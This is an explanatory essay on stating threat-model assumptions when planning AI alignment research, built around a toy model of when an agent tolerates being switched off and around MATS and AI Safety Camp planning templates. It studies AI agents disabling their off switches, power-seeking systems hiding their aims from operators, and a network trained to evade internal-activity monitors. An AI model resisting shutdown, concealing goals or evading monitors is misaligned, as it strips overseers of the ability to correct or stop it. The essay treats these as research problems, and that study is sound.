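# Making threat-model assumptions explicit when planning AI alignment research

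## What does it mean for a research question to depend on a threat model?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist yet, so a researcher who picks a question also guesses what those systems will be like, who will build them and what will go wrong. Researchers often leave this guess unstated. If it is wrong, even a correct answer to the question can be useless.

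A *threat model* is an account of how AI comes to cause great harm, covering what people build, who builds it, why it goes wrong and how the harm follows. A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a researcher expects a piece of work to reduce a stated risk. Some mentorship programmes, such as MATS in its *Research Plan* (2024), ask new researchers to write both. The *problem statement* states, in a sentence or formal definition, what the researcher wants to find out.

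An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would change the research plan or make the result useless. A question depends on a threat model when the threat model supplies at least one load-bearing assumption. The usefulness of the answer then depends on the threat model, even if its truth does not. For example, a theorem about idealised agents stays true however AI develops, but in some worlds it may have no value to someone trying to prevent a disaster. A *world* here is one way the future could go, described only by the details that affect whether the research is useful.

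In *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Ruthenis applies this point to his own agenda, a theory of how an agent represents the world around it. If large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, need only more scale to become dangerous, his results will come too late to be useful. If safety requires much finer control over an AI's design than his approach allows, he is, in his words, "basically playing with toys". A critic who held either view could accept all of his mathematics and still call the work a waste of time. Ruthenis holds neither, so he thinks the agenda strikes about the right balance.

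The term "threat model" has a different meaning in computer security, where it describes an attacker, the attacker's capabilities and a target. For example, the attacker might be a criminal group that wants a company's customer database and can read its network traffic but can't enter the building. Engineers choose such a model to decide which attacks their defence has to withstand, and they can choose poorly. An alignment threat model is closer to a forecast than to a choice of this kind, so it can be false. It also doesn't need an attacker, since the harm may come from a product whose makers meant well or from many systems that nobody directs.

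### The switch-off question

A theory student might ask under what conditions a single agent maximising a fixed utility function would let its operators switch it off. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent maximises it by choosing the action with the highest expected number.

A toy version fits in a few lines. Let u be the utility the agent expects if it keeps running and s the utility it expects if it shuts down. Let p be the probability that the operators press the switch, and c the cost to the agent of disabling it. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it expects p·s + (1 − p)·u. If it disables the switch, it expects u − c. It leaves the switch alone when the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

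c ≥ p(u − s).

In words, the agent tolerates the switch when it would lose at least as much by resisting as it expects to lose by cooperating. The student can spend years refining this, for instance by making the agent unsure about u or letting it build successors, without changing the following assumptions.

- There is one agent. Switching it off ends the danger, because no copy or rival system carries on.
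- The agent has an explicit utility function, so that u and s are definite numbers that stay put.
- There is no second chance. The agent decides once, and the answer has to be right beforehand. If developers could watch an early, weak agent disable its switch, then change the training and try again, a crude test might serve them better than a proof.
- The operators want to press the switch and can. The whole of this sits inside p. Set p to zero, because the operators have noticed nothing wrong or are earning too much from the agent, and the inequality holds for any agent whatever. The switch stays intact and the harm happens anyway.

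The student's threat model doesn't explain why people would build a utility maximiser. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people get to AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he loosely means a powerful AI system), and a risk model, which explains how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. He can easily fill in the risk model for a utility maximiser, because a system that plans towards a goal has reason to seek power, survival and resources. He can also easily suggest remedies, such as building agents that maximise less hard or that learn the right goal from human behaviour. But he has only two question marks for the development model, and he doesn't say how likely AGI is to be a utility maximiser.

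Shah found the opposite gap in the systems that laboratories were building. He thought language models and deep reinforcement learning (neural networks that learn from reward) were both plausible routes to AGI, but he had no risk model for either and so no remedies to propose. He tries to supply both a route to AGI and a risk model, starting with neural networks that acquire general skills by training on diverse tasks. In his scenario, the world then changes, for example because of a pandemic, and the system adapts competently and keeps its large influence but no longer does what people want. Interpretability work and adversarial training make sense as responses to that scenario, but it is much less clear whether a theorem about fixed utility functions does.

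### Where threat models differ

The student has in effect chosen a position on each of the matters below, mostly without noticing that there was a choice.

| Respect | Positions people hold | What the switch-off question assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of progress | From human level to far beyond it in days; or years of steep but visible change | Too fast for a second attempt |
| Leading systems and actors | One far ahead; or many of similar strength | One agent, one group of operators |
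| How developers build the systems | Around an explicit goal; or by training neural networks on broad data | An explicit, fixed utility function |
| Source of the failure | Misaligned goals; misuse or war; gradual loss of human influence | The agent's goal conflicts with shutdown |
| Who is able to respond | The developers alone; governments and rivals too; nobody in time | Operators who want to press the switch and can |

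Gradual loss of influence is the position that newcomers find hardest to picture, since it has no moment of disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an uncontrollable system takes over in one overt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions feed into each other until society crosses a threshold it can't come back from. An off switch is clearly desirable in the decisive case, but in the accumulative case it is hard to say which system should have one or when anyone should use it.

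The rows of the table constrain each other only loosely. Faster progress leaves less time for techniques to spread, which makes a single leader more likely. But two rival laboratories could go through a very fast transition together, and one project could pull ahead slowly.

### Where the fast, single-system picture came from

Two of the student's assumptions have a traceable history. *Fast takeoff* means that AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman so quickly that there is little time to react or correct mistakes. The *single-system assumption* is that one AI system or project gets so far ahead that its behaviour alone decides the outcome.

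In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI would improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself further, and leave everything else behind within weeks or hours. Hanson doubted that any small team or single mind could do this. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly builds tools for making better tools until it can take over the world's industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968. Engelbart had the right ideas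 decades early and a skilled team devoted to improving its own tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced no competitors. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a resource for its next improvement, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson said that information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, and that designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added others. The single-system assumption was therefore a contested forecast from the start, and it depended on identifiable conditions.

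The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the picture its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts lists his categories of takeoff as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). He also supplied the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, and the book contains many scenarios, but most readers seem to remember the one in which a single hostile system quickly takes over.

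A student can inherit this picture without reading either book. A founding paper defines an agent that has a utility function U and acts once. The next paper cites that set-up and changes one condition. Someone who joins the literature five papers later sees U and "the agent" as notation, without the arguments about speed and leads that once justified them. This is an *inherited framing*, a way of posing a problem that a researcher takes over from a mentor or a founding text without examining its assumptions. Because the definition already builds in a fast takeoff, no supervisor has to tell the student to assume one.

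The main early alternative came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds historical examples, such as British output, which followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. By Christiano's proposed test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

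Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast. If world output doubles in four years, it grows about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, and Christiano expected the critical period to last only a few years. The difference for the student is that weaker agents would come first, when people would already be watching them, and some of those agents might resist being switched off while mistakes were still survivable.

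Yudkowsky answered the post in a September 2021 chat that turned into a long conversation with Christiano. In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano apparently raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. But almost all of that probability lay close to the boundary he had drawn, and his probability of an abrupt leap had fallen below 10%. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also bears on the dispute, but a student who wrote "fast takeoff" in a plan would still have to say which of these events they meant.

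Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, noticed that people who stopped assuming a fast takeoff tended to stop assuming a single winner too. He argued from historical cases that one project could dominate even without a sudden jump. If he is right, the student could drop the "no second chance" assumption and keep the "one agent" assumption, or something close to it.

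### How far researchers disagree

If alignment researchers all held one threat model, leaving it out of a plan would cost little. The best direct evidence that they did not is now old. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a remainder:

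- a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of world domination (the scenario that people remember from Bostrom);
- many AIs learn to seek influence during training and then fail catastrophically;
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- someone misuses AI on purpose.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual respondents' estimates varied much more than these medians suggest. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the single-system scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Confidence in the answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0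 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario. According to the survey report, this may only mean that other disasters now seemed likely to come first.

The survey's scenarios overlap, and its definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was so wide that it covered a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion. The authors agreed that their instructions should have been clearer and wrote that they would do many things differently a second time. A 2022 survey of AI researchers asked for the overall probability of very bad outcomes but did not cover scenarios in detail, so it can't show whether the spread has narrowed. Although the 2020 numbers are weak evidence about which scenario is likely, they are decent evidence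 that a student at the time could not assume a colleague had the same one in mind.

Two years later, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team found more agreement when they reviewed published threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022). DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* classifies these models along two axes. The first is the technical cause. In *specification gaming*, flawed training feedback rewards something other than what a competent, well-motivated AI would have done. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system stays capable in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The second axis is the path to catastrophe, which runs either through a misaligned system that seeks power or through complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

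Five of the threat models fell in the same cell, which combines both technical causes with a power-seeking system, and the team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. Part of the contrast with the survey comes from the choice of material. The team reviewed popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, so its table doesn't cover war or misuse. It put question marks in two cells, both for goal misgeneralisation that causes harm through interacting systems, and said it had analysed the multiple-system path very little. The best-known authors can agree on the best-known path and still disagree a lot about everything else.

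The team also asked which threat model would most likely be behind a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In its answer, developers scale up large neural networks and tune them on human feedback, which produces a system that judges plans by a metric nobody intended. The system seeks power and hides this, and society responds poorly to the warning signs it gets. A system that weighs outcomes might roughly obey the student's condition, c ≥ p(u − s), even though nobody wrote down u. Because the system conceals its aims, the operators see no reason to use the switch, so p is close to zero and the condition holds for as long as the deception lasts.

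## What do mentorship programmes ask researchers to write down?

Suppose the student takes the switch-off question to MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. In the summer of 2024 its fellows had to submit a research plan by 19 July. MATS wanted roughly two to five pages and estimated that they would take five to eight hours to write. A plan had to contain:

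- a project description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000;
- a plausible AGI threat model, or one or more risk factors, for the project to address (a risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one, such as careless safety practices);
- a theory of change, with the main ways the project could fail and the reasons for choosing it;
- the activities and outputs for the rest of the programme;
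- a brief outline of what could follow.

MATS modelled this document on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that many fellows approach afterwards. It wanted fellows to evaluate their projects critically, but also to learn to explain the importance of their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. These aims can conflict. A fellow who discovers that a project matters only under a fast takeoff should say so in a critical evaluation, but may prefer to leave it out when trying to persuade a funder. The instructions reduce this pressure a little. Fellows could list unknowns, ask questions and depart from the plan later, and MATS recommended "reasoning transparency", which means showing readers the basis for each claim and how sure the writer is of it.

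### How MATS scored the plan

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders looked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | An explanation of the importance, tractability and neglectedness of the proposed work |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism; key assumptions and uncertainties; ways to fail; possible misuse of the results |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific tasks and outputs; enough time and resources; a timeline |

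Importance, tractability and neglectedness measure how much the project would help, how feasible it is and how few other people are doing it. None of the 20 points depends on how likely the threat model is or what it assumes, so a fellow could earn them with a threat model copied unchanged from the reading list. Six of the eight works that MATS named on that list concern AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and none of the eight is mainly about how fast AI will progress or how many systems will lead.

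Neglectedness is awkward to reward here because researchers sometimes leave a question alone after concluding that it matters only in a world they consider unlikely. If that is why few people work on agents with fixed utility functions, the student gains points for a reason to doubt the topic's importance.

In the theory-of-change part, graders checked whether the plan named key assumptions or unknown variables that might affect its impact and, under reasoning transparency, whether it indicated key uncertainties and assumptions. MATS didn't fix how many of the 40 points these two checks were worth. Both rely on the fellow noticing the assumption or a grader noticing that it is missing.

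The student could write a respectable plan along these lines. The threat model is a superhuman agent that disables its off switch and takes over. The theory of change is that developers will use a theorem about when agents tolerate shutdown to identify which agents are safe to build. The key assumptions are that advanced systems will behave roughly like utility maximisers and that developers will read the result. The main way the project could fail is that the theorem is too hard to prove.

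A grader would probably find little to mark down in this plan. But it leaves out its assumptions that there is one agent, that nobody gets a second attempt, and that the operators will want to press the switch. The rubric doesn't require the fellow to consider what would remain of the project if ten companies ran systems of similar strength, or if people lost control gradually. A fellow could do this anyway and put the result under "key assumptions", but it would take up space in a short document and earn no points of its own.

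### Later versions of the plan

The parts of the plan stayed the same for at least another year. MATS described the winter 2024–25 document as consisting of a threat model or risk factor, a theory of change and a plan for the research, and MATS (2025) described the following summer's document in nearly the same words.

MATS seems to have given the plan more weight in its decisions over time. In summer 2024, it told fellows that their mentor's assessment was still the main criterion for staying on after the first phase, and that mentors would take the plan into account. A year later, it based those decisions largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan, in which reviewers and fellows don't know each other's names. MATS (2025) also used the plans to pick ten teams for spotlight talks at its closing symposium. These higher stakes give fellows more reason to think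 carefully about the plan, but also to make it persuasive.

MATS has also changed its scoring. Its internal analysis, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), notes that rubrics differ between cohorts and calls the ninth cohort's the most ambitious in scope. It suggests that this rubric may measure something like "AI risk reduction" as distinct from skill at carrying out research. The analysis doesn't list the new items, so they may close the gap in the 2024 rubric. The public descriptions for summer 2026 are vaguer. MATS (2026) told applicants that the first milestone had "in the past" been a project proposal or research plan, but didn't list what the next one would contain.

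### The AI Safety Camp template

In AI Safety Camp, unlike in MATS, a research lead proposes a project and then recruits a team, normally three to five people including the lead. The camp asks leads to write the proposal with a potential team member in mind. The organisers accept unfinished proposals, help to improve them, and publish the final version of each accepted plan. The lead can therefore state the project's assumptions before anyone else has committed time to it, and people who doubt those assumptions can decline to join.

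The template has a question about how the project would reduce risk if it succeeded, then one about which assumptions about how AGI or human society would work make the theory of change tractable, though neither uses the term "threat model". This wording is more useful to the student than MATS's "key assumptions", because someone who has spent weeks on a theorem will tend to list the theorem's assumptions, such as a fixed utility function. The word "society" draws attention to the operators, who appear in the student's formula only as p, the probability that they press the switch. The student might then consider whether they would press it if a rival company kept its own agent running.

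Under "Acknowledgements", AI Safety Camp also asks whether any specific writing or person has been a major influence. This question is useful because an honest answer from the student would identify the source of an inherited framing, though a lead could answer with just a name.

The questions about assumptions are optional prompts for leads who are unsure what to write. The template also has no obvious place for a result that is correct but useless. Its question about a backup plan covers things that go wrong during the project, and its section on downsides covers projects that make the world worse. Under that section's guidance, a project has no downside risk if the worst realistic outcome is that it achieves nothing, and the time the team could have spent on something else doesn't count as a downside.

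### The X-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a questionnaire for researchers to analyse how one of their papers affects existential risk. MATS includes the paper in its reading list and links to it from the rubric. The questionnaire has fifteen questions: eight on long-term impact, six on whether the work improves safety more than it improves general AI capabilities, and one for anything else. Some call for a written answer and others for a tick.

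Question 5, "Result Fragility", is the one about assumptions. A researcher ticks the box if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, if nobody has demonstrated them on leading-edge tasks or models, or if they are highly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings that a developer chooses before training). One tick covers all three, so a reader can't tell which applies. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that fragile research is less likely to influence how people build AI, and that deep learning has so many plausible ideas that an untested one has relatively low expected value. The student would have to tick the box, which would count against the project for being theoretical but wouldn't help the student work out which assumption the findings depend on or under what conditions that assumption fails.

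The fragility box also covers only the findings. One of the paper's filled-in examples is about adversarial training, which makes a neural network more reliable by training it on inputs that someone has altered slightly in the most damaging way. According to the example answer, an advanced AI pursuing a flawed objective would behave like an attacker who knows every weakness of that objective, so methods that resist attackers should help. The answer also includes an objection, that the mathematical measure of a "slight" alteration may not be relevant to such objectives, and a reply, that the method could still work with a different measure. The fragility box is left empty, which seems right for the experiments, but the case for the work's importance depends on the comparison between the AI and an attacker, which no box covers.

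Two other questions would help the student more. Question 7 is whether the approach depends on human reliability, and Hendrycks and Mazeika support it with a maxim known as Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." An off switch depends on operators noticing that something is wrong. Question 8 is whether the approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic value. If it does, they take this as evidence that nobody will adopt it without firm regulation. Switching off a profitable agent directly sacrifices economic value. Answering both questions honestly would lead the student to identify the assumption that the operators are willing and able to press the switch, but not the assumption that there is only one agent.

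The student answers Question 4 by describing a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Nearly everyone has such a scenario ready, but one favourable scenario doesn't show how many others exist where the work would make no difference.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to a strict reading of what MATS asks for, because they think it is a mistake to require every project to show a direct link to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including feedback loops, competitive pressure and poor safety culture, and a direct causal chain from a project to a prevented failure omits most of them. Their sheet therefore has a separate question for "diffuse effects", and MATS's option of naming a risk factor allows something similar. Their point about accidents is fair, but a project that "improves safety culture"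 sounds useful in any scenario, and its assumptions are harder to find.

### Mentors, managers and discussion groups

Fellows don't write the plan alone, and the others involved could in principle supply what the rubric lacks. The fullest account of these people is a retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues on the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, which had 63 fellows.

Fellows already had projects when they submitted their plans, halfway through a ten-week research phase. MATS chose its mentors first and admitted fellows to suit them, so applying to a particular mentor meant accepting much of that mentor's threat model. Most often, mentors would "shape" the choice of project, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. One mentor's fellows continued projects they had begun before the research phase. The order was much the same in 2026. MATS describes a stream in agent foundations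 (the theory of idealised agents), the closest match for the student, that is meant to settle each fellow's topic by the second week. A fellow who finds a bad assumption while writing the plan could lose several weeks of work and has only about half the programme left, so it is tempting to look for a threat model that fits the project.

One reasonable defence of this arrangement is that MATS tries to choose mentors who together form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", as Rocket and colleagues explain. If the programme as a whole covers several threat models, each project needn't hold up under all of them. This defence depends on how diverse the portfolio is. The mentors that winter represented ten research agendas, but 52% of the final presentations were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and MATS planned to reduce its share. A portfolio also works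 better when each fellow knows which bet their project belongs to, because otherwise they can't tell when that bet has failed.

The programme's research managers were staff, separate from the fellows' mentors, who held regular check-ins with fellows. In the pilot, a manager asked each fellow every week about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for the mentor. Nothing on that list concerned the reason for doing the project. But the managers also ran a workshop and office hours on the research plan, and one fellow reported that a manager had encouraged them to think about their theory of change. Another valued having an "orthogonal perspective" from someone who wasn't their mentor. Rocket and colleagues give a good reason for having managers who aren't mentors. Mentors evaluate fellows, so fellows sometimes hide problems from them. Losing belief in the project's threat model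 is presumably one of the harder problems to bring up with a mentor.

It is less clear whether a manager could judge such a doubt. Of the mentors who had worked with a manager, 40% suggested that their manager could use more research experience. One mentor was grateful that the manager knew how to structure reports, which let the mentor concentrate on the content.

MATS did set aside time for the disputed questions themselves. In each of the first seven weeks, fellows could join a discussion group of 60 to 90 minutes, with a reading list and a facilitator. The topics were, in order:

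1. how AGI will arise;
2. whether the world is vulnerable to AI;
3. how hard alignment is;
4. how to prioritise AI safety research;
5. what AI laboratories are doing;
6. which governance measures would reduce risk;
7. what good futures look like.

These questions overlap heavily with the matters on which threat models differ. The median fellow attended four of the seven sessions, 51% would have preferred fewer, and another 5.7% many fewer. Fellows' comments suggest several reasons. One said that the reading and the meeting took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another thought the discussion too basic for people who already read LessWrong, and many wanted stronger facilitation. The figures therefore don't show that fellows considered the questions unimportant. MATS responded by planning to make the groups opt-in, but a fellow who has never doubted a threat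 model is unlikely to opt in to a discussion of it. The session on priorities also came in the fourth week, when most fellows had a project and the plan was nearly due.

### What a stated threat model looks like

Farr's *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* (2025) is a public grant application for a conceptual project that began at AI Safety Camp. Farr revised it from an earlier application for the MATS extension. The application has headings for the threat model, importance, tractability and neglectedness.

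Farr questions mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it. He argues that researchers who rely on it for safety assume that the structures they find will stay fairly stable as AI becomes more capable, and that these structures are a reliable basis for claims about safety. His main evidence against the second assumption is work by Bailey and colleagues (2025), who trained a network to comply with harmful requests while evading monitors that read its internal activity. Each time the defenders retrained their monitors, the attackers retrained the network to evade them, as many as 70 times.

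He then lists scenarios in which one or both assumptions fail. Developers might attach new tools to a model, or replace the current kind of network with another. AI systems might help design their successors, or modify themselves. A system might reorganise its internal processes so that each looks harmless, or a deception might be spread across several systems so that no single one contains it. This list is much better than "a misaligned agent takes over", because someone who disagrees with Farr can point to the scenario they doubt, and the two assumptions are specific enough that an experiment could provide evidence against them.

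The threat model covers in detail why a safety check might stop working, but has little on who would be running the system or how a failed check leads to a catastrophe. The MoSSAIC application also identifies other people's assumptions more carefully than its own. Its executive summary gives a timeline in which the limits of current methods are exposed within two years, new methods are developed in two to five, and widespread adoption follows. Neither the summary nor the list of scenarios gives dates for the changes Farr worries about. In one of his scenarios, AI systems start redesigning themselves, and if that happens in the third year, the new methods will be late.

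Farr also needs someone to act on his findings. He hopes to influence safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use, and he notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken an interest in them. A weaker safety case prevents harm only if a developer or regulator is willing to hold a system back because of it. This is the same assumption as the student's p, although Farr's project doesn't involve an off switch.

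The pull towards persuasion is visible in how the summary presents the project as timely. It cites "recent challenges" in applying interpretability to Mamba, a newer type of network, but a footnote in the full proposal says the results were in fact promising and that existing techniques seemed to carry over well.

Farr's summary lists three risks that could stop him from finishing the project: the existing literature may be too thin, the ideas may be hard to formalise, and six months may be too short. It doesn't mention that he could finish on time, be right about interpretability, and still find that AI had changed too quickly for anyone to use the result. He would still get credit for naming failure modes under the 2024 MATS rubric, because the three he lists are real.

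## How do you write a theory of change that shows its assumptions?

MATS referred its fellows to two guides for writing a theory of change. One is a workshop by the researcher Michael Aird, and the other is a web page by Effective Thesis, which advises students on their theses. Both adapt a method from the evaluation of social programmes. Much like the student, the people who ran those programmes relied on assumptions they had never written down, so when a programme disappointed, it was hard to tell which assumption had failed.

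### From job training to research

Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), proposed that evaluators of community anti-poverty programmes should test the theories behind the programmes as well as measure their results. Her simplest example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. Its sponsors assume that these people lack jobs mainly because they lack skills and good work habits. Weiss broke this theory into fifteen steps. Young people have to hear about the training, sign up, attend and learn. Then decently paid jobs have to exist in the trades they learned, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay. She thought failures along this chain helped explain why such schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10% in the best cases.

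Some of the fifteen steps are outside the trainers' control. Better teaching won't help much if there are few entry-level jobs, and Weiss noted that the sponsors may never have considered a lack of jobs as a rival explanation of youth unemployment. She also gave a reason for colleagues to compare their theories. A preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection may work under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers, and the two can cancel out each other's efforts without knowing why.

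Weiss wanted evaluators to focus on the steps that are central and still in doubt, rather than test every step. Evaluators of programmes for quitting smoking, for example, check whether participants quit but not whether quitting improves health, because earlier research has settled that.

The method proved easy to do badly. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations of this kind and found that the evaluators didn't always explain how their data related to the programme's theory.

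A research project is harder to describe this way than a training scheme, because nobody knows the findings at the start. Aird (2022), in *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, deals with this by focusing on who would use the findings. He lists six ways research can go wrong. In four of them, the work is accurate and clearly written, but it has no bearing on an important topic, has no bearing on an important decision, is hard for decision-makers to use, or never reaches them. He warns against being satisfied with "filling a gap in the literature", since a gap can exist without anyone needing it filled.

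In his main example, a researcher wants to reduce the risk of a very large nuclear war. They ask funders, policy staff and other researchers which decisions they are unsure about, and learn that these people don't know how best to prevent huge increases in nuclear arsenals. The researcher studies that question, then writes up what the answer implies for the people they consulted and sends it to them.

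### Working backwards from the harm

Aird calls this *backchaining*, which means starting from the desired result and working back to the research. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* gives a similar procedure for students. Applied to the switch-off question, it produces five steps:

1. **The harm.** A highly capable agent disables its off switch and takes control, and its operators can't stop it.
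2. **The decision that would have to change.** A developer releases the agent without good grounds for believing that it will leave the switch alone.
3. **Who makes the decision.** The people at the company who choose how to train the agent and who approve its release.
4. **What they would need to know.** Whether this agent will leave its switch alone, including in situations they can't test beforehand.
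5. **What the research would deliver.** A theorem that states when an agent leaves its switch alone, in terms that engineers can check.

The student then reads the chain forwards, from the theorem to the prevented harm, and completes the sentence "this holds only if ..." at every link. Without these conditions, the chain is only a list of hoped-for events, which the Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* calls a "logic model". It says that a theory of change adds mechanisms, assumptions, risks and context. In 2019 the evaluator John Mayne proposed a checklist for the conditions, which is reproduced in BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*. Two of his checks are whether each assumption is a condition for the next effect and whether the timing is plausible. Timing matters here because a theorem that comes after the developer has settled on a design may be too late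 to affect it.

Finally, the student marks the conditions that the research itself depends on. One is "The agent has something like a fixed utility function", because without it the theorem describes a different kind of system. The student can leave "The release team reads the paper" unmarked, because they can send the team a summary without changing the research. Marking these conditions is important because the standard prompts focus more on getting findings to users. Of the six questions about assumptions in Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, four are about who will use the findings, how to reach them or where to publish. Only the first is about the beliefs that make the research seem useful.

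Writing down the conditions can show even people who teach the method what their evidence depends on. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, published a theory of change for its own training programme in 2023. Its staff saw that several pieces of their evidence of success depended on funders always making sound decisions, because they had been counting a charity's funding as a sign of its impact. They said this reinforced the importance of the outside evaluations they had planned.

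### The switch-off theorem, link by link

| Link | This holds only if | Built-in assumption | Illustrative probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The student proves when an agent leaves its switch alone | The idealised agent is simple enough to analyse | Fixed utility function and a single decision, as premises of the proof | 0.8 |
| 2. The theorem describes the agent that the developer builds | A trained system behaves roughly like a maximiser of a fixed utility function (load-bearing) | Explicit, fixed utility function | 0.5 |
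| 3. Engineers turn the condition into a test they can trust before release | They can estimate the quantities in it, and the agent behaves the same way after release (load-bearing) | No second chance | 0.5 |
| 4. The developer builds the property into the agent it releases | The result arrives in time, and the developer will accept the cost even if rivals don't (load-bearing) | Operators want to be able to switch the agent off | 0.4 |
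| 5. The switch prevents the harm | The operators notice the danger and press it, and no other system carries on (load-bearing) | Operators want to press the switch and can; one agent | 0.6 |

The fixed utility function appears twice because it makes the proof easier but the fit with real systems worse, so the student can't judge it by the proof alone. Suppose a more realistic agent that is unsure of its own goal would lower the first probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and raise the second from 0.5 to 0.7. The probability that both links hold would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42, which is hardly worth a year of harder mathematics. If the second probability rose to 0.9 instead, the combined probability would be 0.54, and the change would be worthwhile.

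The "no second chance" assumption appears at link 3. Without this assumption, a rough test is enough to satisfy the link, but the theorem is also less necessary.

Link 5 changes the theorem itself. The toy condition, c ≥ p(u − s), also holds when p, the probability that the operators press the switch, is close to zero. For the chain to reach a prevented harm, the agent has to leave the switch alone however likely the operators are to press it. Since p is at most 1, the condition the student needs is

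c ≥ u − s.

This condition is harder to satisfy. A developer has to guard the switch so well that trying to disable it would be worse for the agent than being shut down, or train the agent to care less about shutdown. Either could be expensive or reduce performance, so link 4 is the least likely to hold.

### Putting numbers on the links

The probabilities in the table are invented to show the method. Each one is conditional, meaning that it assumes that all the earlier links have held. If L₁ to L₅ are the events that the five links hold, then

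P(all five hold) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × ... × P(L₅ | L₁, ..., L₄)

= 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048,

or about 0.05. The individual numbers are more useful than the product. If the student could make link 4 certain, the product would rise to 0.12. Making link 2 or link 3 certain would raise it to 0.096, and making link 1 certain would raise it only to 0.06. Left alone, a theory student will probably spend nearly all of their time on link 1.

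The lowest number isn't automatically the first one to investigate, because some checks take much longer than others. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends doing whatever is most informative per unit of time. One way to measure this is the time a researcher expects to save by skipping the remaining tasks after the first failure. Suppose check A takes a weeks and passes with probability x, check B takes b weeks and passes with probability y, and failing either ends the project. Doing A first takes a + xb weeks on average, and doing B first takes b + ya. So A should come first when

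(1 − x)/a > (1 − y)/b.

The student could investigate link 4 in one week, by asking people who work on releases what they would give up for a guarantee about shutdown, and link 2 in three weeks, by running experiments on existing agents. Starting with link 4 would then take 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 weeks on average, and starting with link 2 would take 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 weeks. Link 4 is the most worth investigating here because it is both the weakest link and the quickest to check. By the same measure, starting with two years of work on the proof would be the least informative choice.

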